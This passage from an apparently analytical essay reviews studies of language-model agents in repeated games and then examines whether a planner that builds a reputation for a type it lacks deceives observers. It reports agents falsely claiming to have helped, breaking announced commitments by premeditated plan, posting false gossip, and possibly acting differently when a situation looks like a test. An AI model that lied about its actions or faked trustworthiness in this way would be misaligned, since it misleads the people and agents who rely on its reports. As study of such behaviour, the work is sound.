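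When agents can gossip, the recipient writes a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and all agents can read it before later meetings. Otherwise, only the recipient knows what the donor did.

The researchers also told some agents how many rounds the game would last and others that it would continue indefinitely, although the program stopped both games at the same point. In the indefinite version, they set the discount factor to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.99. A donor with a good reputation can gain 5 in its next meeting, so helping can be worthwhile only if the discount factor is at least 0.2 and other agents learn of the help.

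The table shows the share of donors who helped. The discount factor is 0.99 unless the heading gives another value. Helping can be in a selfish donor's interest only in the last two columns.

| Model | Known end, gossip | Endless, no gossip | Endless, gossip, 0.1 | Endless, gossip, 0.5 | Endless, gossip, 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
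| DeepSeek-V3.1, not thinking | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.96 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The first two rows closely match the theory. GPT-4o Mini helped much more often when there was gossip, but whether gossip could bring any benefit made no difference. Even in the game with a known end, 96% of its donors helped. If every agent had refused in its last turn as donor, the figure could not have been higher than 75%.

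Some averages come from runs with very different results. Qwen3's average of 0.69 has a standard error of 0.24, about the largest possible with so few runs, so some of its groups must have cooperated almost throughout and others hardly at all. This is consistent with the theory, because everyone refusing to cooperate is an equilibrium even with gossip.

The models' stated reasons sometimes include the right calculation. With a discount factor of 0.5, one DeepSeek agent in thinking mode valued continued cooperation at about 2, and the correct value is (0.5 × 5 − 1) / (1 − 0.5²) = 2. The model can evidently do this calculation, though its written reason may not be what produced its choice.

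Zhu and colleagues also advised agents to use backward induction in games with a known end, and to check in endless games whether a single deviation would benefit them. When they removed this advice from the endless game with gossip, o4-mini and DeepSeek in thinking mode still cooperated every time. They don't report the same test for the game with a known end, so some agents may have refused to cooperate there mainly because they were advised to reason backwards from the last round.

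#### What others will make of a signal

In another version, recipients could send only a 1 or a 0 instead of a message. Donors played by o4-mini helped 99% of the time when Zhu and colleagues told everyone that 1 meant approval and 0 a warning, but only 20% of the time without that explanation. One of the donors given no explanation refused because, it said, nobody had agreed what the signals meant, so the signals could not enforce anything. Its recipient then sent a 0, the signal the convention would have required.

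I think this is the study's best evidence that an agent's behavior can depend on how it expects observers to interpret a signal. But the explanation made little difference to GPT-4o Mini, which helped 99% of the time without it and 100% with it.

#### False reports

Zhu and colleagues also let donors publish a report on their own act alongside the recipient's message. DeepSeek in thinking mode still helped in 100% of cases and o4-mini in 94%, and their reports were almost always true. Three other models cooperated far less than before.

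| Model | Helped, recipient's message only | Helped, donor also reports | Truthful reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.36 |

One Qwen3 agent refused to help but claimed that it had. It expected the recipient to contradict it, and reasoned that "future agents may weigh conflicting reports uncertainly". The agent was planning for what others would believe, though it planned badly. No agent in the Qwen3 groups helped another, so they all earned 0.

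Recipients had less reason to lie, because a message about a donor does not directly affect the recipient's own payoff. Yet a Gemini agent publicly thanked a donor who had refused to help, and a Qwen3 agent condemned one who had helped. These messages look more like mistakes than strategy. Zhu and colleagues also added two agents that always refused to help, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than these two, partly because they could check the gossip against their own experience.

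#### Investors and sellers

In a trust game, one agent invests part of its money, the program triples the investment, and the other agent decides how much to return. DeepSeek agents in thinking mode invested nothing without gossip, but with it they invested 70% of their money and returned 47% of the tripled amount. GPT-4o Mini agents invested 39% and returned 67% even without gossip, when agents gained nothing by returning money.

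The researchers also turned the product-choice game into a market with six sellers and six buyers. When buyers could post reviews, sellers run by DeepSeek in thinking mode supplied high quality 99% of the time, up from 11% without reviews. Their average payoff rose from 1.06 to 1.91, close to the 2 that a seller would earn if it could publicly commit to high quality.

Kimi-K2's sellers also supplied high quality 99% of the time with reviews, up from 26% without them. But buyers chose the more expensive customised product only 38% of the time, so the sellers gained little from their reputation, and their payoff fell from 1.05 to 0.76.

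Sellers played by o4-mini supplied high quality 82% of the time without reviews, although this always reduced their payoff by 1 and no later buyer could learn of it. This result fits poorly with Zhu and colleagues' claim that reasoning models cooperate only when they benefit from it. In the donation game without gossip, however, the same model had refused to donate every time.

### Models as judges

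Gossip is useful to a planner only if the planner can predict what others will approve of. Pires and colleagues studied this by asking 21 models to judge donors "good" or "bad" in 43,200 short scenarios. In each scenario, a donor helps or refuses someone whom the model already considers good or bad. The scenarios varied in wording, in what the recipient needed, and in the names of the two people, which suggested different genders and cultural backgrounds.

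All the models except Llama 2 7B generally agreed that it is good to help a good person and bad to refuse one. They disagreed about bad recipients:

- Claude 3.5 Haiku was close to image scoring, which considers only the donor's act.
- Most models fell between image scoring and simple standing, which also excuses refusing a bad recipient. Newer and larger versions tended to be closer to simple standing.
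- Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B fell between image scoring and shunning, which condemns helping and refusing a bad recipient alike.
- Llama 3.3 70B was the only model close to stern judging, which requires donors to refuse bad recipients.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 had no consistent rule for bad recipients.

An agent that refuses to help a known cheat would therefore improve its reputation with Llama 3.3 70B and damage it with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Models from the same company can differ too, as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. Most models' judgments also changed somewhat with the names in the scenario, and more with its context.

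In the simulations of people who adopt one model's verdicts, most models' rules led to cooperation levels between 0.5 and 0.75 when reputations were public. Llama 3.3 70B's rule did best with public reputations, as stern judging generally does, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's held up better with private ones, as image scoring generally does. GPT-4o's rule closely resembled simple standing, but it supported little cooperation because GPT-4o sometimes judged donors good after they had refused to help a good recipient. Even occasional approval of this kind makes it easier for people who never help to keep a good reputation.

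Instructions can change how a model judges, but not always for the better. When the researchers told models to maximise cooperation, every model tested moved towards image scoring. That shift makes sense if opinions are private, but when reputations are public, image scoring supports less cooperation than simple standing or stern judging. Llama 3.1 8B called every donor bad when asked to consider what would happen if everyone judged as it did.

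The simulated people could only copy more successful strategies from a list of three. If the agents were also language models, they might learn what their judge rewards and adapt to it.

### Announcements and broken promises

An agent can also try to shape beliefs before it acts, by announcing what it will do. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, tested whether agents keep to such announcements. In each round, five agents write private plans and then announce an action in turn. After seeing all the announcements, each chooses what to do. At the end of the round, each agent learns what the others announced and did, and gives each of them a trust score from 1 to 5. Each agent sees the scores it gave before it plans the next round.

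An agent breaks its commitment if its final action differs from the one it announced. Shi and colleagues call the breach premeditated if the announcement differed from the agent's private plan. The premeditation rate is the share of breaches that are premeditated.

They ran six games, each 20 times for ten rounds, with groups made up entirely of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama-4-Maverick:

- In the diners game, five people split a bill equally. The expensive dish is always better for the person who orders it, but everyone does better if all order the cheap one.
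- In the bar game, going out is enjoyable only if fewer than half the players go.
- In the fishing game, catching too many fish in total destroys the lake.
- In the volunteer game, everyone who has not volunteered loses heavily if nobody else does.
- In the public goods game, players contribute tokens to a pool that grows by half before they share it equally.
- In the weakest-link game, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort.

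The table shows the percentage of announcements that agents broke in rounds 1, 2, 5 and 10.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diners | 90, 97, 100, 92 | 100, 6, 22, 21 | 96, 99, 98, 98 |
| Bar | 46, 32, 59, 43 | 39, 45, 40, 27 | 100, 99, 98, 99 |
| Fishing | 86, 77, 69, 71 | 95, 76, 48, 41 | 31, 9, 7, 7 |
| Volunteer | 10, 19, 36, 33 | 60, 68, 63, 58 | 98, 41, 59, 70 |
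| Public goods | 97, 62, 11, 5 | 100, 17, 6, 8 | 89, 87, 87, 90 |
| Weakest link | 57, 19, 15, 11 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 72, 52, 12, 10 |

Each model's honesty varied by game. Over all ten rounds, Llama broke 10% of its announcements in the fishing game and 99% in the bar game. In the diners game, GPT-5.2 and Llama had planned more than 90% of their breaches in advance. In the volunteer game, GPT-5.2 had planned fewer than 5% of its breaches, so when it broke an announcement, it had usually changed its plan after the other agents' announcements.

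#### Honesty without cooperation

Agents can break their announcements without harming anyone. In the diners game, Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which gave all five of them close to the cooperative payoff of 3.

Keeping an announcement doesn't necessarily help anyone either. Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round of the diners game but only 6% in the second. Their average payoff stayed at 2, so they were still ordering the expensive dish but had mostly stopped promising not to. GPT-5.2 became honest in the same way in the public goods game, breaking only 5% of its announcements by the last round, when its payoffs imply that agents were contributing less than a tenth of a token each.

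Honesty and cooperation increased together most clearly among the Claude agents in the public goods game. Judging by their payoffs, their average contribution rose from zero to about two of their five tokens as they began to keep their word.

#### Does trust respond?

Agents trusted each other less where they broke more announcements. Across the 18 combinations of model and game, the published averages for trust and broken announcements have a correlation of −0.87. In Claude's groups, average trust rose from 1.00 to 2.92 in the diners game and from 1.00 to 4.19 in the public goods game. Among GPT-5.2 agents in the diners game, average trust never rose much above 1.

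The scores reflect whether agents did what they announced, not how well they treated others. In the diners game, Llama agents gave one another an average score of only 1.07, although they were ordering the cheap dish for everyone's benefit. Scoring this way is reasonable, because the researchers had defined a 5 as "reliably follows through", but it makes a high score weak evidence that an agent is safe to depend on.

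Bad experience did not always make agents more careful. When one Llama agent joined four GPT-5.2 agents in the diners game, it averaged a payoff of 0.82 per round and they averaged 2.37. Since all five split the bill equally, these payoffs imply that the GPT-5.2 agents chose the expensive dish almost every time, while Llama chose the cheap one in about 31% of rounds. With four Claude agents, Llama chose the cheap dish in about half the rounds and averaged 0.02. The losses lasted through all ten rounds, although Llama saw what the others had ordered after each round.

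Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats others' announcements as commitments, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as talk. This may be true of groups with a single Llama agent, but it doesn't explain the results for groups with two. Two Llama agents averaged 4.38 when grouped with three GPT-5.2 agents, who averaged only 1.53, but did badly when grouped with three Claude agents. I would not infer from these results how any of these models would treat another in a new game.

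#### What the agents knew about the future

These results are weak evidence about planning for reputation because of what the agents were told. The first-round prompts that Shi and colleagues print give no sign of a second round, and none of the printed prompts gives the number of rounds. The researchers also told agents that their final choice was "PRIVATE", although everyone would see it a moment later. An agent that took this literally had no reason to protect its reputation in the first round. Claude's sudden improvement in two games came just after it could first see that its choices were public and that play continued.

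The planning instructions also contain separate questions about what the agent will do and what it will announce. This may suggest to a model that the two are supposed to differ, which would raise both the number of broken announcements and the share that look premeditated.

### Planning or habit?

The investment condition suggests a way to tell planning from habit. An agent that plans for its reputation should behave better when others will find out what it does, and when enough of the future remains for their opinion to matter. An agent that cooperates out of habit should respond much less to either condition.

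Zhu and colleagues varied both gossip and the game's length. By this test, o4-mini and DeepSeek in thinking mode behave like planners in the donation game, and GPT-4o Mini does not. GPT-4o Mini may have learned that people behave well when others will talk about them, without connecting this to any later benefit. DeepSeek without thinking also responded to gossip and to the game's length, but at a discount factor of 0.1 it helped 27% of the time, compared with zero in thinking mode. The model already largely followed its incentives without thinking, and step-by-step reasoning seems to have made it do so more consistently.

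Throughout Shi and colleagues' study, every agent's choices became public, and no agent knew how many rounds were left. They cite a 2026 benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues in which the cooperation produced by repeated play weakened when partners changed, so some of these agents may respond mainly to partners who can repay them directly.

A model that passes the test in the donation game may have recognised the game and recalled the answer rather than planned, since game theory textbooks state that selfish players cooperate in endless games and defect in games with a known end. The high quality that o4-mini's sellers supplied without reviews fits this explanation better than careful planning, which would have led them to save the cost. Models also sometimes act differently when they judge a situation to be a test, and a donation game with its payoffs spelled out is easy to recognise as one.

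The agents that followed the theory most closely also showed no sign of imitating a committed type. In the game with a known end, they refused to help almost from the start, whereas the borrowers in Camerer and Weigelt's experiment repaid early loans and defaulted later. Zhu and colleagues gave their agents no reason to think that anyone was committed to helping, and the researchers' argument for cooperation relies on a convention of refusing to help those who have refused. The agents' reputations were therefore closer to what Cabral calls trust than to a belief about type.

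To test whether ordinary agents imitate agents that always help, researchers could tell them that a few such agents are present, fix the number of rounds, and record when the ordinary agents stop helping. The instructions should leave out advice about backward induction and present the task as ordinary work, such as handling a series of customer complaints. If agents kept helping longer when more rounds remained, and stopped earlier when nobody would find out, habit alone would be a poor explanation.

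## Whether keeping up a reputation for a type one does not have is deception

A strategic planner that imitates a committed one benefits from observers' doubt about its type, which it could clear up. Whether this is deception depends on how deception is defined and how much observers know about such imitation.

Suppose a planner plays the trust game once with each of five observers, who see everything that happened before their turn. There is a 0.6 chance that the planner is committed to honouring trust. If it is strategic, it honours the trust of the first four observers, earning 1 from each, and exploits the fifth, earning 2, for a total of 6. If it exploited anyone earlier, later observers would refuse to trust it and it would earn at most 5.

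The fifth observer knows all this and still trusts the planner, because trusting gives an average payoff of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2, even though the observer loses 1 if the planner is strategic.

### What counts as deceiving someone

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), deceiving someone traditionally means intentionally giving them a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Carson extends this to making someone persist in a false belief. Mahon, who wrote the entry, also requires the deceiver to work by producing evidence. On his account, a man who drugs his friend into believing in vampires has not deceived him, but a man who writes a bogus book about vampires for his friend to read has. Chisholm and Feehan's definition is the broadest, since it includes keeping someone from acquiring a true belief and doesn't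 require intention.

People can deceive without words. In Kant's example, a person packs a bag as though leaving on holiday, in order to catch a thief. An honoured act can work the same way, since the planner performs it partly for what others will conclude from it.

Sobel (2020), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, offers a definition for a sender who knows the true state of affairs and a receiver who does not. A message m is deceptive if the sender could have sent another message n such that

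μ(· | m) = p × μ(· | n) + (1 − p) × ρ

Here μ(· | m) is the receiver's belief after m, and μ(· | n) is the belief the receiver would have had after n. The belief after n must give the truth some probability. The number p is at least 0 and less than 1, and ρ is a belief that gives the truth no probability. So the receiver's belief after m is a mixture of the belief n would have produced and one that rules out the truth. If only two types are possible, this means the receiver would have given the truth a higher probability after n than after m.

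Sobel allows acts to serve as messages. When a strategic planner honours trust, later observers put the probability that it is strategic at only 0.4. If it had exploited someone, they would have put it at 1. The planner therefore deceives later observers every time it honours trust. Unless it can credibly announce its type, it can avoid deceiving them only by exploiting someone.

Sobel treats harm separately from deception. A message is damaging if a different message would have led the receiver to a better decision. The planner's good record damages the fifth observer, who would have refused a planner with a bad record and lost nothing.

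Alon and colleagues include harm to the victim in their definition of deception. A deceptive policy must earn the deceiver at least as much as any other policy would. For some part of the game, the victim must think a false type at least as likely as the true one, and must earn less than expected as a result. The fifth observer fits this description of a victim, having given the false type a probability of 0.6 and earned −1 after expecting 0.2.

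This verdict can change for reasons that seem to have little to do with deception. If an observer lost only 0.5 from being exploited, the fifth observer would trust a planner with a reputation of 0.4. A strategic planner could then exploit that trust without meeting the definition, because the observer had correctly thought the planner was more likely to be strategic.

Ahmadi and colleagues define play as non-deceptive if it follows a fixed, publicly known mixture of actions. By this definition, a planner that announces it will toss a coin each round to decide whether to honour trust is not deceptive, although it exploits half of those who trust it. A strategic planner that everyone knows will always honour trust is also not deceptive, whatever its reasons.

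Most of these definitions require the deceiver to have some idea of how others will interpret its acts. A learning agent that has only discovered that a high image score brings rewards may not count as a deceiver, however badly it misleads people. Chisholm and Feehan's definition would still include it.

### Can someone who knows the strategy be deceived?

There is a simple argument that building a reputation in equilibrium deceives nobody:

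1. In equilibrium, observers know what each type of planner does.
2. They start with accurate odds for the types and revise them by Bayes' rule.
3. Their beliefs are therefore right on average. Among planners with a reputation of 0.6, 60% are committed.
4. Someone whose beliefs are right on average has not been given a false belief.
5. Deception requires a false belief, so nobody has been deceived.

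Sobel quotes Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, who define deception as inducing false beliefs and exploiting them, and who consider such beliefs "clearly incompatible with traditional equilibrium analysis". The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* illustrates the same problem with a predator that copies its prey's mating signal. Once the prey have adapted, a signal that mates and predators both send is not evidence for either, and it no longer shifts the prey's beliefs in the wrong direction. The post cites the philosophers Fallis and Lewis as willing to accept that the signal is then not deceptive, though they agree that it seems deceptive.

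The claim about averages is correct, and it holds even for the imitating planners alone. In the chain-store example, a weak chain that meets the third-to-last rival fights one time in three, which raises its reputation from 0.10 to 0.25. Otherwise its reputation falls to zero. Its average reputation afterwards is 0.083, so the beliefs of rivals who face weak chains end up slightly closer to the truth on average.

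But rivals can be right on average over many encounters and still be deceived in a particular one. When a weak chain fights, the remaining rivals become two and a half times as confident in a false belief about its type, and the chain fights in order to produce that effect.

Sobel makes the same distinction. In his analysis, a rational receiver is not deceived "on average", but the sender still causes the receiver to make a worse decision in some cases, and the receiver knows this will happen. In poker, for example, good players know that their opponents sometimes bet heavily on weak hands, and they still fold to some of those bets. Few people would say that a bluff becomes honest when the other players know how often to expect one.

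#### Misleading or leaving in the dark

It is less clear that the fifth observer in the trust game holds a false belief. Philosophers' definitions of deception treat belief as all or nothing, but this observer only assigns a probability of 0.6 to the planner being committed. The planner also did nothing to produce that opinion. Observers started at 0.6 and learned nothing from seeing trust honoured four times, because both types would have honoured it.

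The strategic planner has thus kept observers from learning the truth. Chisholm and Feehan count this as deception, while Mahon argues that keeping people ignorant is different from deceiving them. When the weak chain fights the third-to-last rival, it goes further and moves observers' beliefs away from the truth. A planner can therefore follow a single strategy that at first only withholds information and later misleads people.

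Sobel considered judging a message against the receiver's initial belief. By that standard, the planner in the trust game would not be deceiving anyone. He rejected it partly because a message could count as deceptive without influencing anyone's belief, and because a sender might have no way to avoid deceiving. His own definition avoids both problems, but it has the awkward result that a planner deceives people by treating them well.

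The equilibrium argument may be better suited to a different question, whether the fifth observer has any complaint. This observer accepted a favourable bet at known odds, much as poker players accept that others will bluff. The five observers as a group also gain from the imitation, getting 4 − 1 = 3 from a strategic planner instead of nothing. Sobel similarly notes that receivers can be better off in an equilibrium with damaging messages than in one where messages convey nothing. The group's gain may not comfort the fifth observer much, since it went to the other four.

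### Observers who know only the averages

Outside a model, observers rarely know what each type of planner does in every round. Jehiel (2026), in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, argues that people in complex environments face too many different situations to collect enough evidence about each, so they are more likely to form expectations from coarse statistics about how others behave.

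Ettinger and Jehiel (2010), in *A Theory of Deception*, showed that such knowledge can be entirely correct and still leave people open to deception. Sobel describes a simple example in which a planner and an observer play the same game twice. The table gives the planner's winnings, which equal the observer's losses.

| | Observer plays left | Observer plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Planner plays up | 5 | 3 |
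| Planner plays down | 0 | 7 |

The planner is equally likely to be rational or coarse. In equilibrium, a coarse planner plays up in both rounds, while a rational one plays up and then down. The observer correctly believes that coarse planners always play up and that rational planners play up half the time, but does not distinguish between the rounds and so misses that rational planners always play up in the first round.

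At the start, the observer expects up with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Playing right is better only if this probability is above 7/9 (about 0.78), so the observer plays left and loses 5. After the planner plays up, the observer raises the probability that the planner is coarse from 1/2 to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3. It should have stayed at 1/2, because both types play up in the first round.

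The observer now expects up with probability 0.83 and switches to right. A rational planner plays down and wins 7, for a total of 12. It would average about 7.8 over the two rounds if both players were fully rational and everyone knew it.

Ettinger and Jehiel relate this to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain behaviour by character when the situation explains it better. The rational planner plays up because it is the first round, and the observer takes this as a sign of the planner's type.

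The same mistake would be serious in the trust game. A strategic planner honours trust in four rounds out of five. Suppose the fifth observer knows this rate but not which round is the exception. Four honoured acts would then raise the planner's reputation from 0.6 to 0.79, and the observer would expect a fifth with probability 0.96, when the correct probability is still 0.6.

Ettinger and Jehiel (2021), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, tested whether people can profit from this kind of reasoning. Some senders in their experiment were benevolent and others malevolent, and one "key" period counted more than the rest. About a quarter of the time, malevolent senders told the truth until the key period and then lied in it. This tactic earned more than the other strategies senders used. Most receivers who had not yet caught a lie showed no caution in the key period.

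These results are evidence against the assumption that observers know the strategy. In equilibrium, all the tactics that malevolent senders use should earn the same payoff. Honesty followed by a lie earned more, which suggests that receivers' beliefs were wrong even on average. Ettinger and Jehiel could fit the data well by assuming that three quarters of subjects reasoned coarsely. In such a population, the equilibrium argument does not clear the planner of deception.

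### A true belief about conduct

Another defence is that even if observers are wrong about the planner's type, their mistake does not matter. Each of the first four observers only needs to know whether the planner will honour trust today, and each correctly expects that it will. Any one of them would still have trusted the planner after privately learning that it was strategic, because it was going to honour their trust anyway.

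Consumer law provides some support for this. Under the US Federal Trade Commission's guidelines, as Sobel summarises them, a practice is deceptive only if it misleads consumers who act reasonably and materially affects them. A mistake about the planner's type does not materially affect the first four observers.

The planner's reason for honouring trust determines when it will stop. Unlike a planner that acts on principle, one that honours trust only to gain later business will not do so in the last round, when there is none left to gain. Observers who say they rely only on conduct usually mean future conduct as well, and they need to know something about the planner's reasons to predict it.

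The reasons matter even more if the same observer plays every round and the stakes are higher at the end. Suppose the last round counts ten times as much as each earlier one. An observer who trusts throughout gets 14 from a committed planner and 4 − 10 = −6 from a strategic one, or 6 on average. If the observer could secretly find out the planner's type, they would stop before the last round with a strategic planner and keep the 4. Their average would rise to 0.6 × 14 + 0.4 × 4 = 10, so knowing the type is worth 4 to them. A family is in a similar position when it lets a bookkeeper who has been reliable take over an inheritance.

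The defence is more convincing if the game has no last round and the temptation never grows, because the planner's reasons would then make a difference only in circumstances that never arise. Some observers will still care about those reasons, as people care about their friends' reasons, but they lose no payoff in the game by being wrong about them.

### Promises and a reputation for keeping them

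The planner has said nothing so far, but suppose it promises to honour the trust of all five observers while intending to exploit the last. Sobel defines a lie as a statement whose accepted meaning the speaker believes to be false, so the promise is a lie whether or not anyone believes it. The traditional definition also requires the speaker to intend that the listener believe the statement, but the listener need not actually believe it.

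A lie does not always deceive, since buyers, for example, may know exactly how much sellers exaggerate and correct for it. A planner can also deceive without lying. Before the fifth round, a strategic planner can truthfully say that it has never let anyone down, hoping the observer will expect this to continue. The encyclopedia classes such remarks as palters, which are true statements meant to suggest something false.

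Listeners who take statements literally are easier to deceive. Sobel discusses a model by Crawford in which one player announces its move before a game where one player's gain is the other's loss. If both players are fully rational, the announcement may be a lie, but the listener learns nothing from it, so nobody is deceived. If some speakers always tell the truth and some listeners believe whatever they hear, a sophisticated speaker can exploit those listeners. When language-model agents acted against nearly all their announcements and gave one another the lowest trust scores, their situation was closer to the fully rational case, with many false statements but probably little deception.

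#### Keeping one's word as a type

A planner can also build a reputation for keeping its word, whatever action it announces. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022), in *A reputation for honesty*, studied a patient planner that announces its intended action to a new observer in each period. An honest type chooses its announcements strategically but keeps its word whenever it can. An opportunistic type may announce one thing and do another. Each observer sees the current announcement and whether the planner kept its word in each earlier period, but not what it announced or did in those periods.

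In their example, a firm's costs are low in half of all periods and high in the rest, and only the firm knows which. If customers trust the firm, high quality earns it 1 when costs are low and −1 when they are high, while low quality earns it 2 in either case. Customers who trust the firm gain 2 from high quality and lose 3 from low quality. If customers stay away and the firm offers low quality, both sides get 0.

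A firm known for always supplying high quality would have an average payoff of 0. A firm known for keeping its word can average 0.5 by promising high quality only when costs are low. When costs are high, it announces low quality and customers stay away, so no customer ever gets less than they expected.

Fudenberg and colleagues prove that a patient planner of either type gets at least nearly its best commitment payoff in every equilibrium, under two main conditions. Each possible set of actions must sometimes be the only one available, and when the planner makes its announcement, it must nearly always know which actions will be available. Customers ignore a promise only if they think the firm is fairly likely to be opportunistic and break it. Each time the firm keeps a promise they ignored, its reputation for honesty improves, so customers cannot go on ignoring its promises very often.

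If every action is always possible, there are equilibria in which both types of firm earn 0. Honest firms might never promise high quality, and customers would then take such a promise as a sign of opportunism. This can't happen if honest firms sometimes have only high quality to offer.

The planner needs to know what will be possible, or an honest firm may have to break a promise. Fudenberg and colleagues give the example of Lincoln Electric, which promised in 1992 to share its domestic profits with its workers. Losses in foreign businesses the company had recently bought then wiped out the surplus, which made it hard to pay high bonuses.

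The guarantee can fail if observers see everything the planner has promised and done. An opportunistic planner then has to make the promises an honest planner would have made and keep them. More information about the past can therefore make a reputation for honesty harder to earn.

A reputation of this kind leaves less room for deception, because the planner can change its conduct without misleading anyone. If it announced before the fifth round that it would exploit the observer, an observer who believed this would refuse to trust it and lose nothing. But in a game with a known last round, an opportunistic planner would rather promise to honour trust and then break that promise, so its final betrayal would also involve a lie.

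### Five planners compared

The definitions classify five strategic planners differently. Observers initially give each planner a 0.6 chance of being committed. The first planner plays an endless game, and the others play with five observers.

| What the planner does | Carson | Sobel: deceptive? | Sobel: damaging? | Alon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honours trust for ever out of self-interest | No | Yes | No | No |
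| Honours trust, then exploits the last observer | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the same with a naive observer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the same with informed observers, after promising not to | Unclear, but it lies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Honours trust until it becomes committed | Unclear at first, then no | Yes, until it changes | No | No |

The first planner honours trust because observers would refuse to trust it after a betrayal. They would treat it the same way if they knew it was strategic, so it doesn't need them to think otherwise. Its conduct may give them a false belief about its type as a side effect, but that belief isn't part of its plan. Sobel's definition counts the conduct as deceptive because a betrayal would have revealed the planner's type, though nobody would have benefited from learning it that way.

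The second planner needs observers to be unsure whether it is strategic. If everyone knew that it was, the fifth observer would refuse, and so would every earlier one. Sobel uses "bluffing" for deceptive behaviour that the sender would give up if the receiver knew the truth. Only the second planner is bluffing in this sense, and bluffing seems closer to the ordinary idea of deception than Sobel's broader definition does. Carson's definition gives no clear answer for the second planner because it depends on whether thinking something 60% likely counts as believing it.

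That difficulty does not arise with the third planner. The naive observer assumes that a strategic planner would exploit everyone from the start, so a single honoured act raises the planner's reputation from 0.6 to 1. The observer is then certain of something false because of evidence that the planner produced to create that belief. Under every definition in the table, this is deception. The second and third planners behave identically, so whether a planner deceives can depend entirely on the observer.

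The fourth planner's promise doesn't change what informed observers believe if committed planners make the same promise. But it gives the fifth observer a clearer reason to complain, because the fourth planner, unlike the second, can't say that it never claimed to be something it wasn't.

The fifth planner intends to exploit the last observer, but by the last round it has come to value honouring trust for its own sake. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tries to mislead his guards by saying that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. By chance the comrade is there, so the prisoner has lied without deceiving the guards about the comrade's location. The fifth planner likewise tried to mislead observers about the last round but failed, because it turned out to be as trustworthy as they had hoped. It lacked the type it appeared to have in the first round but had acquired it by the last,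 though observers could not have seen the difference.

Such a planner may not know its own type until it faces a serious temptation. The encyclopedia gives two definitions of deception by Carson. One requires the deceiver to know or believe that what it leads others to believe is false. The other requires only that the belief is false and that the deceiver does not believe it to be true. Suppose a planner with a spotless record lets people conclude that it would never betray them, with no idea whether it would. If it eventually betrays them, it has deceived them by the second definition but not by the first.
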